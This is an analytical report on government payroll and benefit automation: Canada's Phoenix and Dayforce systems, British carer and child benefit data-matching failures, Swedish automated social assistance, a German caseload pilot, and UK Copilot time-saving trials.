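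Canada had a warning before it signed its contract with IBM in 2011. Queensland Health, a state government department in Australia, launched a new payroll system for 78,000 employees in March 2010, and many of them soon received the wrong pay. Fixing the problems took more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over C$1.2bn.

Nobody seems to have a settled figure for what Phoenix has cost. When MPs asked in May 2026, Reza said C$4.2bn, the same as the estimate for its replacement. She then said she thought the figure also included the replacement, and offered a written answer. PSAC, a union of federal employees, says in its statement *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* that the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reports of Phoenix's costs.

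### Dayforce

In May 2025 the government confirmed that it would replace Phoenix, along with more than 30 personnel systems, with software called Dayforce. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (March 2026) found that the project, then still at the planning stage, was on course to deliver accurate pay and value for money, but identified several risks.

Old errors could move into the new system. At the end of September 2025 the backlog was 233,653 transactions, affecting 133,619 employees. About two thirds were more than a year old, and 7% were more than six years old. The department had promised to clear everything older than a year by March 2026, but its own reports showed it would miss the target.

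By May 2026 the number of cases more than a year old had fallen from about 155,000 to 88,000. Reza hoped to reach 76,000 by July and zero by March 2027. That would mean clearing about 9,000 a month after July, up from the 6,000 a month expected until then.

In 2024-25, 29% of employees still had an error in their basic or acting pay. Reza told MPs that pay is now 98.6% accurate. The two figures may be compatible, because if 1.4% of payments are wrong and errors fall at random, about 31% of people paid every two weeks will have at least one error in a year.

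The department's preliminary estimate for the Dayforce project is C$4.2bn. Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026) reports that this excludes departments' switching costs and that Auditor General Karen Hogan expects the actual cost to be higher. At the C$70m a year that Phoenix was supposed to save, recovering C$4.2bn would take 60 years. But the government cannot keep Phoenix indefinitely, because the supplier's support could end as early as 2036.

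In January 2026 the department shortened the schedule so that every department should be using Dayforce by March 2031 instead of 2034. It wants to avoid the cost of running two systems for so long. The auditors warned that this leaves less time to test the software, clear the backlog and train staff. The department accepts that the shorter schedule makes it more likely to exceed its time or cost estimates.

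The department has kept several safeguards that the Phoenix project lacked. Three organisations will try Dayforce first, in 2027, and the others will follow in waves. Before the switch, the department plans to calculate pay for all 400,000-plus employees in both systems and compare the results. It is also designing a way to return to the old systems if Dayforce fails. However, the government has not yet agreed simpler pay rules with the unions, so it is paying almost C$4m a year for custom software to handle the existing ones.

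The government expects Dayforce to lower the cost of processing pay, but it has not said by how much. At the time of the audit, the department had no plans to measure whether each transaction would cost less than under Phoenix. It has since agreed to develop such a measure. After Phoenix, it is sensible to leave any saving out of budgets until Dayforce works, but without a measure of costs, nobody could tell whether there was one.

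The department may still lose staff before the work is done. Reza told MPs that about 3,000 people are working on pay. Committee member Sébastien Lemire said the department's plan for 2025-26 ends the extra funding for pay operations and the backlog, reducing spending by C$1.4bn. The government is also cutting jobs elsewhere, and everyone who leaves needs a final pay calculation. By January 2026, 2,273 PSAC members had received notices that their jobs might be cut.

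## Unchecked data matches in British carer and child benefits

Software can also add to an office's work by comparing two sets of records and flagging possible errors far faster than staff can investigate them. Many of these turn out not to be errors. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) left about half of its payroll alerts about carers unexamined for years, while some carers' debts grew. In 2025 HMRC stopped Child Benefit based on travel records, without a check that its staff had made in a trial, and thousands of families wrongly lost payments. In both cases, the staff time needed for the checks would probably have cost little compared with the sums at stake.

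### The earnings limit and the payroll alerts

Carer's Allowance is a weekly payment to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for somebody on a disability benefit. In 2024-25 it was £81.90, and carers could earn up to £151 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole £81.90 for that week, which the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) calls a "cliff edge". It affects only carers with paid jobs, about 144,500 people in November 2024.

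The law requires claimants to tell DWP when their earnings change. DWP can also see these changes itself, because employers report wages to HMRC every time they pay staff. DWP began using these reports in 2014, and in 2018 the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service replaced its earlier data-matching systems. The service alerts DWP when a carer's pay goes above the limit. Someone needs to check each alert because it does not prove an overpayment. The carer may have allowable expenses or may already have reported the change.

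In 2022-23 DWP received about 1.9 million alerts, judged 386,000 worth pursuing and grouped those into 107,500 cases. Staff examined 50,000 cases, or 47%, and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600. The system deleted any case that nobody had opened within 187 days, unless another alert about the same carer restarted the count. Liz Sayce, who led an independent review for the government, heard of one alert that had waited more than five years (Sayce, 2025, *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*).

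### How £1 a week becomes a debt of thousands

Suppose a carer's take-home pay rose from £151 to £152 a week in April 2024. She did not realise that this mattered, and she kept receiving Carer's Allowance.

| When DWP acts | Extra pay she has earned | What she owes |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | £4 | £327.60 |
| After 26 weeks | £26 | £2,129.40 |
| After 52 weeks | £52 | £4,258.80 |

Payroll reports from the carer's employer would have revealed the problem in the first month. When a caseworker finally opens a case, the check covers earnings as far back as 2019, so a carer can learn of several years' debt at once. DWP could add a £50 penalty for negligence.

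Some carers owe less than this in practice. Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, falls by £1 for every £1 of Carer's Allowance, so a carer who wrongly received the allowance may have received too little Universal Credit. But carers have to work this out and ask for the money themselves. Sayce heard of some who had repaid debts that the Universal Credit they were owed should have reduced or cancelled.

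DWP identified about 59,900 new overpayments in 2023-24, of which 3,386 were above £3,000 and 339 above £10,000. The average was £988, down from £1,471 four years earlier, which suggests DWP was catching overpayments sooner. Even so, 136,730 people owed £251.7m at the end of the year. Earnings caused more than half of the new cases, and most of the rest involved people who had stopped providing care. Between 2019 and 2024, DWP detected earnings-related overpayments to one in five carers with paid jobs.

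### Enough staff for half the alerts

DWP told the auditors that it staffed the checks with the money it got from the Treasury, and that checking more would have meant taking staff from other work. Government internal auditors found in July 2024 that DWP had set staffing to meet a target for reducing benefit spending, and that it could meet the target by checking about half of the alerts. In 2023-24 the target was £23m and DWP estimated that it saved £36.5m. The target did not include the debts that carers would have avoided if DWP had checked more alerts.

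The work took 61 full-time equivalent staff and cost £2.3m that year. DWP estimated that it saved £15.71 for every £1 spent. In 2022-23 each case cost about £43 to examine, roughly half a week's allowance. At that price, examining the other 57,400 cases would have cost about £2.5m and taken some 73 more staff. If a quarter of them had also involved an overpayment, staff would have caught about 14,000 more overpayments.

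A quarter may be too high, because DWP's software put the alerts it rated most promising first. But when staff dealt with 76% of alerts in 2024-25, the share that led to an overpayment did not fall, as it should have if the software had sorted them well. Sayce notes that the software ignored how far a carer's pay exceeded the limit. Full checking would therefore probably have saved the Treasury money as well as protecting carers.

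DWP used to ask carers periodically to confirm their details, which stopped overpayments from building up over years. It replaced these reviews with methods that needed fewer staff. In 2019 it told Parliament that the new alerts would help to prevent overpayments, and carers came to expect DWP to check their earnings. Unread alerts can then do harm, because people who think someone is checking have less reason to worry when they hear nothing.

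DWP later showed that it could check every alert. The government funded 27% more resources for the work in the 2024 autumn budget. By November 2025 DWP had cleared the backlog and was handling alerts close to the day they arrived, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2025) page. Texting carers also looked promising and was cheaper. In a three-month trial in 2024, DWP sent more than 3,500 messages telling carers they had exceeded the limit, and nearly 2,000 replied.

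### Guidance that contradicted the regulations

More staff would not have corrected DWP's own mistakes about the rules. The regulations allow it to average earnings that vary from week to week, but in 2020 it issued guidance so narrow that staff told Sayce they never or almost never did so. A carer who earned £170 and £130 in alternate weeks averaged £150 a week, just under the limit at the time. Judged week by week, she would have lost the allowance every second week and owed £2,129.40 after a year.

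Australia's Robodebt scheme made the opposite mistake, averaging income that the law required officials to assess each fortnight. Britain's payroll data seem to have been accurate. Sayce rejected comparisons with the Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose faulty accounts led to wrongful convictions, because the review found no evidence of incorrect data.

Even if staff had worked faster, following the guidance would have produced some wrong debts. But an early call would at least have let a carer change her hours or challenge the decision while the sum was small. Sayce concluded that carers could not tell what they had to report, but DWP treated many of them as negligent. In 2024-25, Carer's Allowance claimants received 46% of all DWP's £50 civil penalties.

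### Reassessing the debts

The government published the review in November 2025 and accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations in full or in part. On 13 April 2026 DWP began to reassess more than 200,000 cases from the previous decade, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026). It expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. The reassessment has £75m in funding over three years, about 30 times what it would have cost to check a year's unread cases. Checking them would not have avoided the whole cost, because the reassessment is correcting the averaging mistakes.

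By late 2026 many carers were still waiting. In an answer of 19 October, published on UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) page, a minister said that most did not need to do anything while their cases were pending, but did not say how many debts had been cancelled so far. Carers whose records DWP has already deleted will have to apply through an online form, which the department aimed to open by the end of the year.

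DWP has continued to collect debts. In March, the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee criticised it for not pausing recovery of those based on the discredited guidance, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Minister for Social Security and Disability* (2026). DWP said in a February answer on Parallel Parliament that the review was "not a substitute for legal proceedings" and did not affect its normal work. It can waive a debt that damages a person's health or welfare, but it approved only three of the 18 requests it received from carers in 2025-26.

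In October 2026 the government announced that it would abolish the cliff edge from 2030-31. Carers will then lose £1 of allowance for each £1 they earn above the limit (Lanyon, 2026, *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*, Which?). Under that rule, the carer in the table would owe £52 after a year instead of £4,258.80. Until the change, a carer who earns a penny above the current £204 limit loses £86.45 a week, so prompt checks still matter.

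### Child Benefit and the missing employment check

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. After a family claims for a newborn, HMRC may not hear from them again until the child is 16, so HMRC can keep paying parents who have moved abroad. In 2024 HMRC tried to find these parents using airline data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the trial and what followed.

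The data could not prove that anybody had emigrated. They included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it, and they left out ferries and trains. Somebody who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin seemed never to have returned. In the trial, experienced staff therefore checked PAYE payroll records for continuing British employment before contacting anyone, which removed 527 of 4,183 cases. HMRC stopped payments in the other 3,656 cases and asked for proof of residence, and 61% of those cases were ineligible.

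HMRC forecast from the trial that the scheme would save £366m over five years, about £14 for every £1 spent. The government agreed to fund 180 more counter-fraud staff. But the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use became available late, so it brought in temporary workers. It thought the PAYE check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. A minister told MPs that HMRC had left out the check "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025).

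Staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk. Two other changes made things worse. The Home Office matches went back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and did not notice at first. For travel to most European countries, HMRC also sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

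Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened their cases. One affected family had missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The table shows the results as of April 2026.

| Result | 2024 trial | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
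| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527, before payments stopped | 5,327, after payments stopped |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 |

HMRC later cleared 14,156, or 59%, of the claimants whose payments it had stopped. A few of them may not have been eligible, because HMRC made it easier to prove residence once the problems emerged. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that HMRC's own earlier count was higher, at about 17,000 payments restored by the end of December.

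The missing check explains fewer than half of the wrongly stopped payments. The other 8,829 claimants would probably have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC stopped payments before making enquiries. It had done the same to 1,411 eligible claimants in the trial, which it judged a success. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided on each suspension, but those staff did not have the payroll evidence that would have cleared thousands of people.

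Before the rollout, HMRC accepted that some eligible families would face a "small additional administrational burden", but argued that this was better than asking every family to confirm its eligibility regularly. That is a fair reason to send some families a letter, but not to stop their payments before they can reply.

### What the check would have cost

HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October and trained its new temporary staff to make a simpler version of the PAYE check. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. The temporary staff could evidently have made some form of the check from the start. Checking all 23,794 claimants would have cost about £1m at the £43 that DWP spent on each carer's case. This is a rough estimate because the two checks differ, but it is far below the £60m that HMRC gives for the rollout's gross savings.

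Without the check, HMRC had to handle over 22,500 calls by February 2026. It could not tell the auditors the average time families had waited for their money. About 7% of the eligible claimants, or roughly 1,000, still had open cases at the end of December. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments, and by April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. It pointed to the low number of complaints, though families who had got their money back may not have wanted to spend more time complaining.

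The scheme restarted in March 2026. Staff now make the PAYE check first, and families have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. The travel data include ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. HMRC opened 50 cases a week at first and 100 from late April, compared with 5,240 in the busiest week of 2025. A separate team reviewed the handling of every case.

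The auditors encouraged HMRC to keep using such data, but HMRC's savings forecast may put pressure on these safeguards. The original forecast assumed that HMRC would find about 15,000 ineligible claims a year, and HMRC still expects broadly the same savings over five years. Results so far suggest that it would find only 2,000 to 2,800 a year at 100 cases a week. It plans to open more cases as experienced compliance officers join the work.

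## Staff time given back to clients in Sweden and Germany

Trelleborg, a municipality on Sweden's south coast, is a well-known example of a public office that says it used automation to give staff more time with clients. In 2017 it let software decide some claims for social assistance, which Swedish municipalities pay to people who cannot support themselves. It has little evidence that clients benefited. Germany has better evidence that such time is worth paying for. Its federal employment agency hired more caseworkers in 14 offices without introducing new software, and researchers measured what happened to jobseekers.

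### How the software came to decide claims

Trelleborg reorganised its social assistance work years before software made any decisions. From 2010 it moved social assistance from its social services to its Labour Market Agency, and made getting applicants into work the main aim. *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making* (Ranerup and Henriksen, 2019) describes the steps that followed. In 2014 the municipality opened a help desk and began calling applicants to a meeting with the agency, often the day after they applied. In September 2015 it introduced an online application form. Applicants no longer had to send in bank statements, and staff normally checked one application in ten instead.

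In spring 2017 the software began to decide social assistance claims. It uses robotic process automation (RPA), meaning programs that do routine office tasks by following fixed rules. These programs log in to other systems, copy information, tick boxes, do calculations and send emails. They cannot learn or handle exceptions they were not programmed for. They suit routine social assistance claims because working out the payment is mostly a matter of adding rent to standard living costs and subtracting income. In *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten*, Arnelid (2021) studied how Sweden's association of municipalities and regions promoted such programs.

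By August 2017 the software was handling about 70% of applications with some help from caseworkers. It decided 41% of those, or about 29% of all applications. Staff made every refusal, so nobody in Trelleborg lost a whole claim on the software's decision alone, whereas people in Michigan did. The software could still underpay someone if its information was wrong.

### Where the caseworkers' time went

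Eticas Foundation, citing a 2019 report by the research group AlgorithmWatch, says the number of caseworkers in Trelleborg fell from 11 to three. Eticas describes this as downsizing the department and does not say what the other eight people did next. In an account published by OECD OPSI, an observatory of public sector innovation, the municipality says the freed time is for supporting citizens. Both descriptions could be true if the municipality moved the eight to other work with clients, but neither includes the number who moved or the extra time that any client received.

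Ranerup and Henriksen found that the caseworkers' role had changed as well as their workload. A caseworker at the Labour Market Agency meets each applicant and judges whether they are doing enough to find work, and the payment depends on that judgement. The extra contact is therefore partly help and partly supervision. One politician admitted that some applicants did not want the job-seeking plan but got it anyway. The researchers interviewed eight politicians, managers and caseworkers but no clients, and acknowledge that insiders may have taken a favourable view.

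Evidence from other parts of Sweden is mixed. Research slides published by Lund University (2023) report that caseworkers met clients more often and handled more cases after automation, but also took on new administrative tasks. *Automatisering*, an interview study of several municipalities, found that automation could free resources for other priorities but risked eroding social work practice. Neither finding quantifies what clients gained.

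### Whether automation moved people into work

Trelleborg's main evidence of success is a rise in the number of people leaving social assistance. In a presentation about the municipality's work, Schlyter (2018) reports that 450 people left for work or study in 2017, up from 369 in 2016. Assistance payments fell 11%, from SEK 39.2m to SEK 34.9m. Arnelid quotes a simpler version from the people responsible for the model, in which 450 people moved from benefits to jobs and the municipality saved about SEK 5m. That version omits the 2016 figure, so it doesn't show that the increase was 81, and it counts people who left to study as having found jobs.

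Only part of this improvement can be due to the software, because it began deciding claims partway through 2017. Trelleborg had aimed to cut the wait from about a week to one or two days, and by 2015 the online form and the simpler process had already allowed it to give 97% of applicants a decision within a day. A 2018 evaluation that Arnelid cites also treats automation as a result of the wider reorganisation, not its cause.

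The reorganisation may have reduced payments because early meetings helped people find jobs, or because the requirement to follow a plan put some people off applying. People who needed the money but didn't apply would be worse off. A stronger job market would also have reduced payments. Trelleborg compared one year with the next but had no similar municipality for comparison, so nobody can separate these causes.

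Even if the reorganisation was the main cause, the freed staff time may also have helped. The municipality pays for both the caseworkers and the assistance, so it saves money on assistance when a caseworker helps someone find a job. Indiana had much less reason to keep its caseworkers because the federal government funded its food stamps.

### The resignations in Kungsbacka

The state innovation agency Vinnova paid about SEK 1.2m to spread the model to other municipalities between December 2016 and April 2018, according to its *Implementation of the Trelleborg model*. In Kungsbacka, south of Gothenburg, 14 of the 16 social workers resigned in protest. Arnelid reports that they doubted a program could assess people individually and feared that some residents would fall between departments and miss out on help they were entitled to.

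Inspectors later found some of the problems that the social workers had predicted. Sweden's Health and Social Care Inspectorate, IVO (2020), examined 13 cases after receiving complaints. In six of them nobody had assessed the person's needs, and in four the assessment had been done between 2009 and 2014. Six cases involved households with children, and none of those files recorded what the children needed. Two files mentioned violence but did not show whether staff had asked about it, assessed the risk or offered support.

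In Kungsbacka, applicants did not normally meet the caseworker who decided their claim. They met a labour market officer, who looked into their ability to work but not their family or living situation. A problem at home might have come up in that meeting, but the officer had no duty to investigate it.

The municipality had also told recipients that once its online system started, it would reject any application with a mistake. IVO pointed out that Swedish law requires an authority to help people correct an incomplete application. Some people could not use a computer, and others had trouble reaching a caseworker by phone. These complaints resemble those from Indiana.

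Software probably did not cause these failures. Kungsbacka opened its online application in April 2019, a month after the inspectors had interviewed clients, and the decision does not mention software deciding claims. Losing most of the social workers would have damaged the service under any model, and some of the outdated assessments were several years older than the reorganisation. The thirteen cases were chosen after complaints, so they cannot show how common the problems were.

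Kungsbacka argued in its defence that assessing everyone the same way protected their legal rights. It said it offered an adapted plan to people who could not manage the standard one, and that three specialists from its family services coordinated help for those with particular needs. IVO still found that several decisions lacked the individual assessment the law requires.

### The legal dispute and later use

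Trelleborg's use of software to make decisions was legally doubtful when Arnelid wrote in 2021. A 2018 law had allowed state agencies to automate some decisions, but the law on municipalities had not changed. Other municipalities' programs therefore only proposed a decision, which a social worker had to approve. Trelleborg considered its practice lawful. In 2020 the government set up a committee to consider how municipalities could automate decisions.

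The social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman that Trelleborg could not produce documents showing how its software reached decisions. Applicants may not have known that software was involved. One caseworker told Ranerup and Henriksen that staff avoided saying a robot managed the application: "We say that it is read automatically."

Fewer municipalities have adopted such software than once seemed likely. Seventeen used it at the end of 2019, and more than 100 planned to, according to Arnelid. A later study, *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, found that about 10% used it, or roughly 29 of Sweden's 290 municipalities.

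Trelleborg has kept social assistance under its labour market board and seems to have taken on work for neighbouring Svedala. Minutes from Svedala kommun (2025) show the board presenting its 2024 accounts for social assistance and job support in Svedala. Some of the capacity Trelleborg gained may therefore now serve Svedala's residents. In June 2025, Trelleborg's labour market administration supported national proposals to limit payments to larger households and payments above the standard amount (Trelleborgs kommun, 2025). It continues to favour stronger incentives to work.

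Swedish public services may have plenty of other work for staff freed by automation. In *Artificial Intelligence for Public Use*, Lodefalk, Engberg and colleagues (2025) simulate the next 20 years and find that public-sector demand for labour would grow by 15% without further use of AI. In their main scenario, AI cuts that growth by 11 percentage points. The simulation assumes the size of AI's productivity gains, so it is not evidence that those gains will occur.

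### Germany's extra caseworkers

In May 2007, Germany's federal employment agency began placing 490 additional caseworkers in 14 of its 779 local offices to test the effect of giving caseworkers more time for each client. *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* (Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) covers the pilot's first year. The agency planned for one caseworker per 70 people on unemployment insurance, but because unemployment was falling, the pilot offices ended up with one per 40, compared with one per 100 elsewhere.

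The agency wanted at least one pilot office in each of its ten regions, a range of labour market conditions, and buildings with room for more staff. Because the choice was not random, Hainmueller and colleagues matched each pilot office with three similar offices on 30 characteristics, such as local unemployment, wages and the mix of clients. They then compared changes over time, as Wu and Meyer did in Indiana. Results in the two groups had moved in parallel in the two years before the pilot.

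| Outcome in the first year | Pilot offices before | Effect of the pilot | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local unemployment rate (the agency's clients only) | 3.0% | 0.39 points lower | −13% |
| Average time out of work | 160 days | 6 days shorter | −4% |
| Share of unemployed clients who found a regular job | 31.7% | 1.9 points higher | +6% |

The effect on time out of work is the least certain of the three. Other ways of making the comparison gave reductions of four to nine days, some not statistically significant. The estimates for the unemployment rate varied less.

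Besides gaining staff, pilot offices signed agreements to shorten unemployment and get more people into work, and headquarters monitored their progress. They also had to assign at least 30% of their caseworkers to finding vacancies with employers, compared with about 20% elsewhere. Hainmueller and colleagues argue that the agreements cannot explain all the gains, because benefit spending and the unemployment rate also improved even though neither was a direct target. This is a weak argument, since both will fall if an office gets people into work faster.

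The pilot could also have understated the effect an office would see from freeing its own staff. Most of the new caseworkers came from private firms or straight from university and had only four to 12 weeks of training. Experienced staff might do more with the same time.

The researchers found no sign that the pilot offices succeeded at their neighbours' expense by filling jobs that other offices' clients would have taken. If anything, clients of neighbouring offices found work slightly sooner, probably because the pilot offices added more vacancies to the database that all offices share. It is less clear whether the effect would hold if every office had more caseworkers, or in a recession. The pilot year was a boom, and the study ends in April 2008.

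### Whether the savings covered the salaries

The 490 caseworkers cost €34.5m in the first year, about €2.5m per office or €70,000 each. Even after paying for them, the pilot offices cut spending by €1.2m more per office than the matched offices did, equal to 3.4% of the pilot offices' previous spending on benefits. The extra staff must therefore have reduced benefit payments by about €3.7m per office, or roughly €1.50 for every €1 spent on salaries. An earlier version of the study, Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2011), found that the savings covered the staff costs after about ten months.

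The margin of error runs from a net saving of about €2.6m per office to a net cost of about €0.1m, so the pilot may only have broken even. The calculation also leaves out the cost of office space and equipment, which would reduce the saving, and the extra tax paid by people in work, which would increase it.

When software frees a full post, a manager can cut the post or keep the caseworker and give them clients. In Germany, cutting the post would have saved about €70,000 a year. Keeping the caseworker would have saved about €105,000 in benefits, if the pilot's average result held for one more person. The German agency could see both savings because it pays the benefits as well as the salaries.

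The gain to jobseekers is less clear. Their earnings in the first year back at work rose by about €3.1m per office, less than the estimated €3.7m fall in benefits, so their combined income may not have risen. The two estimates are uncertain and cover different periods, and the study did not count earnings after the first year.

Caseworkers with more time also penalised more people. The monthly rate of sanctions, which are penalties for reasons such as missing an appointment or not looking hard enough for work, rose by 0.86 percentage points, a 63% increase. The number of newly registered vacancies rose by about 6%. The study does not separate the benefit savings due to better help from those due to sanctions.

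### Other trials of smaller caseloads

*The Impact of Lower Caseloads in Public Employment Services on the Unemployed* reports on an Austrian trial that suggests this distinction is important. The trial used random assignment, which protects better against hidden differences between the groups than the matching used in Germany. Caseworkers with fewer clients held more meetings, made more job offers, assigned more people to programmes and imposed more sanctions.

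Unemployment spells became shorter, partly because people found jobs faster. But more people left the labour force over the next two years. Women and foreigners spent more time outside it, and wages in the jobs people found did not change. An agency that counts only how many people leave its register would count those who left the labour force as successes too. Trelleborg's falling payments likewise don't show whether people found work.

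Earlier studies also found weaker results for the long-term unemployed, who resemble Trelleborg's clients more than Germany's insurance claimants do. Hainmueller and colleagues cite Dutch research in which smaller caseloads helped the short-term unemployed but had no significant effect on the long-term unemployed. In a study of American welfare-to-work programmes, caseload size had no significant relationship with earnings. Neither study was an experiment, so offices with harder cases may already have had more staff. A small experiment in four German offices did find some evidence that smaller caseloads helped the long-term unemployed.

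Staff could also use freed time to make benefit decisions more accurate, though the German study did not measure whether accuracy improved. Britain's checks on carers' earnings suggest that more accurate decisions could bring a much higher return than the €1.50 from helping jobseekers, but no experiment has tested this.

Software would usually free far less caseworker time than the German pilot added. Jobseekers in the pilot offices each had two and a half times as much caseworker time as those elsewhere. The 3.8% time saving that South Korean workers reported from AI would give each client only about 4% more. If the effect were proportional, that would shorten unemployment by about four hours per person. Each extra hour of caseworker time might help as much as it did in Germany, but a single office could not detect so small a change in its own results.

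## British AI trials and Treasury savings targets since 2024

Germany's employment agency knew how much caseworker time it was adding because it hired the caseworkers, but an office that buys software has to estimate the time it gains. Since 2024 British departments have tried to estimate how much time staff save with Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other programs they already use. Copilot drafts and summarises text, takes meeting notes and searches for documents. Meanwhile the Treasury has set savings targets that partly depend on staff getting more done with such tools.

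### Three trials of Microsoft Copilot

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest trial, which gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations. Two of the 12 published their own evaluations: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). All three trials began in autumn 2024.

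| | Across government | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who had them | Staff in 12 organisations | Volunteers and nominees in central offices | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
| Main evidence | Survey of 7,115 users | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | One-week diaries from 300 users |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved per document drafted to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
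| Evidence on output | Users' opinions | Users' opinions, compared with non-users' | No robust evidence of higher productivity |

The figure of 26 minutes saved per day comes from one survey question near the end of the cross-government Copilot trial. Staff picked a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. Over a working year this comes to 13 days per person. The question gave staff no way to report that Copilot had made them slower, a flaw that Parker also found in other studies of AI at work.

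Respondents were probably keener on Copilot than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive staff saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the active respondents, the average saving would be about 21 minutes.

DWP made a stronger comparison because it also surveyed staff without Copilot licences. It estimated how long people in each group spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and summarising documents. After adjusting for grade, age, type of job and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot users spent 19 fewer minutes a day on these tasks.

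DWP's 19-minute figure is the average of its estimates for eight tasks, so it does not measure the same thing as the earlier 26-minute figure. The estimates range from nine minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and they add up to 155 minutes, about a third of a working day. That total is hard to believe, because only 30% of DWP's users thought Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. Some of the gap between the groups probably comes from differences in their work, or in how they estimated their time, that the adjustments did not remove.

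Estimates of the time saved in the DWP trial range from 10 to 37 minutes a day, depending on the method. DWP's estimate was 19 minutes after it adjusted for interest in AI, but only 10 to 12 minutes before. The evaluators think that people who are keen on AI would otherwise spend longer on these tasks, which would hide part of the benefit. But they had no measurements from before the trial, and using Copilot for several months may have made people more interested in AI. Users' own estimates average about 37 minutes when scored in the same way as the cross-government survey.

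The Department for Business and Trade asked licence holders to log each use of Copilot for a week, recording how long the task took and estimating how long it would have taken without Copilot. If someone threw away what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot, analysts counted the time as a loss. These corrections halved the average saving on summarising research, from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The 26-minute figure comes from a survey question and was not corrected in this way.

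Researchers at the department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18 and a half, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for the others. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. Still, a survey of time savings alone would have counted the slides as a gain despite their low accuracy.

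### What staff did with the time

At DWP, 89% of users who saved time said they used it for other work, and about 60% used some of it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. In interviews, they mentioned spending the time on projects, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. Some took breaks they used to skip. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade gave similar answers, and a few went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

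These time savings are hard to see in a department's output. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot found no robust evidence that the time saved was raising productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence against Copilot, because the evaluators collected little data on productivity and interviewed only six of those colleagues. But it is consistent with the Korean survey, in which time saved had almost no relation to output.

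The Copilot evaluations measured effects on staff, so they do not show whether the public gained. DWP judged quality by asking users how satisfied they were with their own work, and it gave no licences to jobcentre staff. Officials who spend 20 more minutes a day on strategy may give ministers better advice, but that does not get claimants quicker answers.

Copilot made mistakes often enough that its output needed checking. In the Business and Trade diaries, 22% of respondents said they had seen it present false or misleading information as fact, and others may have missed such errors. DWP's users generally reviewed what Copilot wrote before using it, but a few said the checking took so long that they might as well have done the work themselves.

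### Evidence from the front line

The cross-government trial included operational staff, who handle cases or deal with the public, and they were among the most satisfied users. But the most junior grade supplied only 14 of the 7,115 survey responses. Digitisation has already reduced junior administrative jobs the most, and the trial provides little evidence of how generative AI would affect those that remain.

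Hospitals provide better evidence because they can count patients. Great Ormond Street Hospital led a London-wide study of software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Some of the time saved clearly became capacity. Time spent on paperwork fell by 51.7%, and each doctor treated 13.4% more patients per shift, according to the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026).

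The government's ten-year health plan applies the result to every emergency department in England and estimates capacity for 9,259 more patients a day. This assumes that doctors' time limits each department. If patients are waiting for a bed or a test result, doctors who finish their notes sooner cannot treat more patients. Time and patient numbers also don't measure the accuracy of the notes, and the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute study found serious mistakes in theirs.

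### The £45 billion estimate

The government estimates that fully digitising public services could bring gains of £45bn a year. It expects these to come from moving people to online services, automating manual work such as checking planning applications, catching more fraud by computer, and producing policy advice with fewer staff. The estimate is about 25 times the Government Digital Service's 2012 forecast, which covered only central government's transactions.

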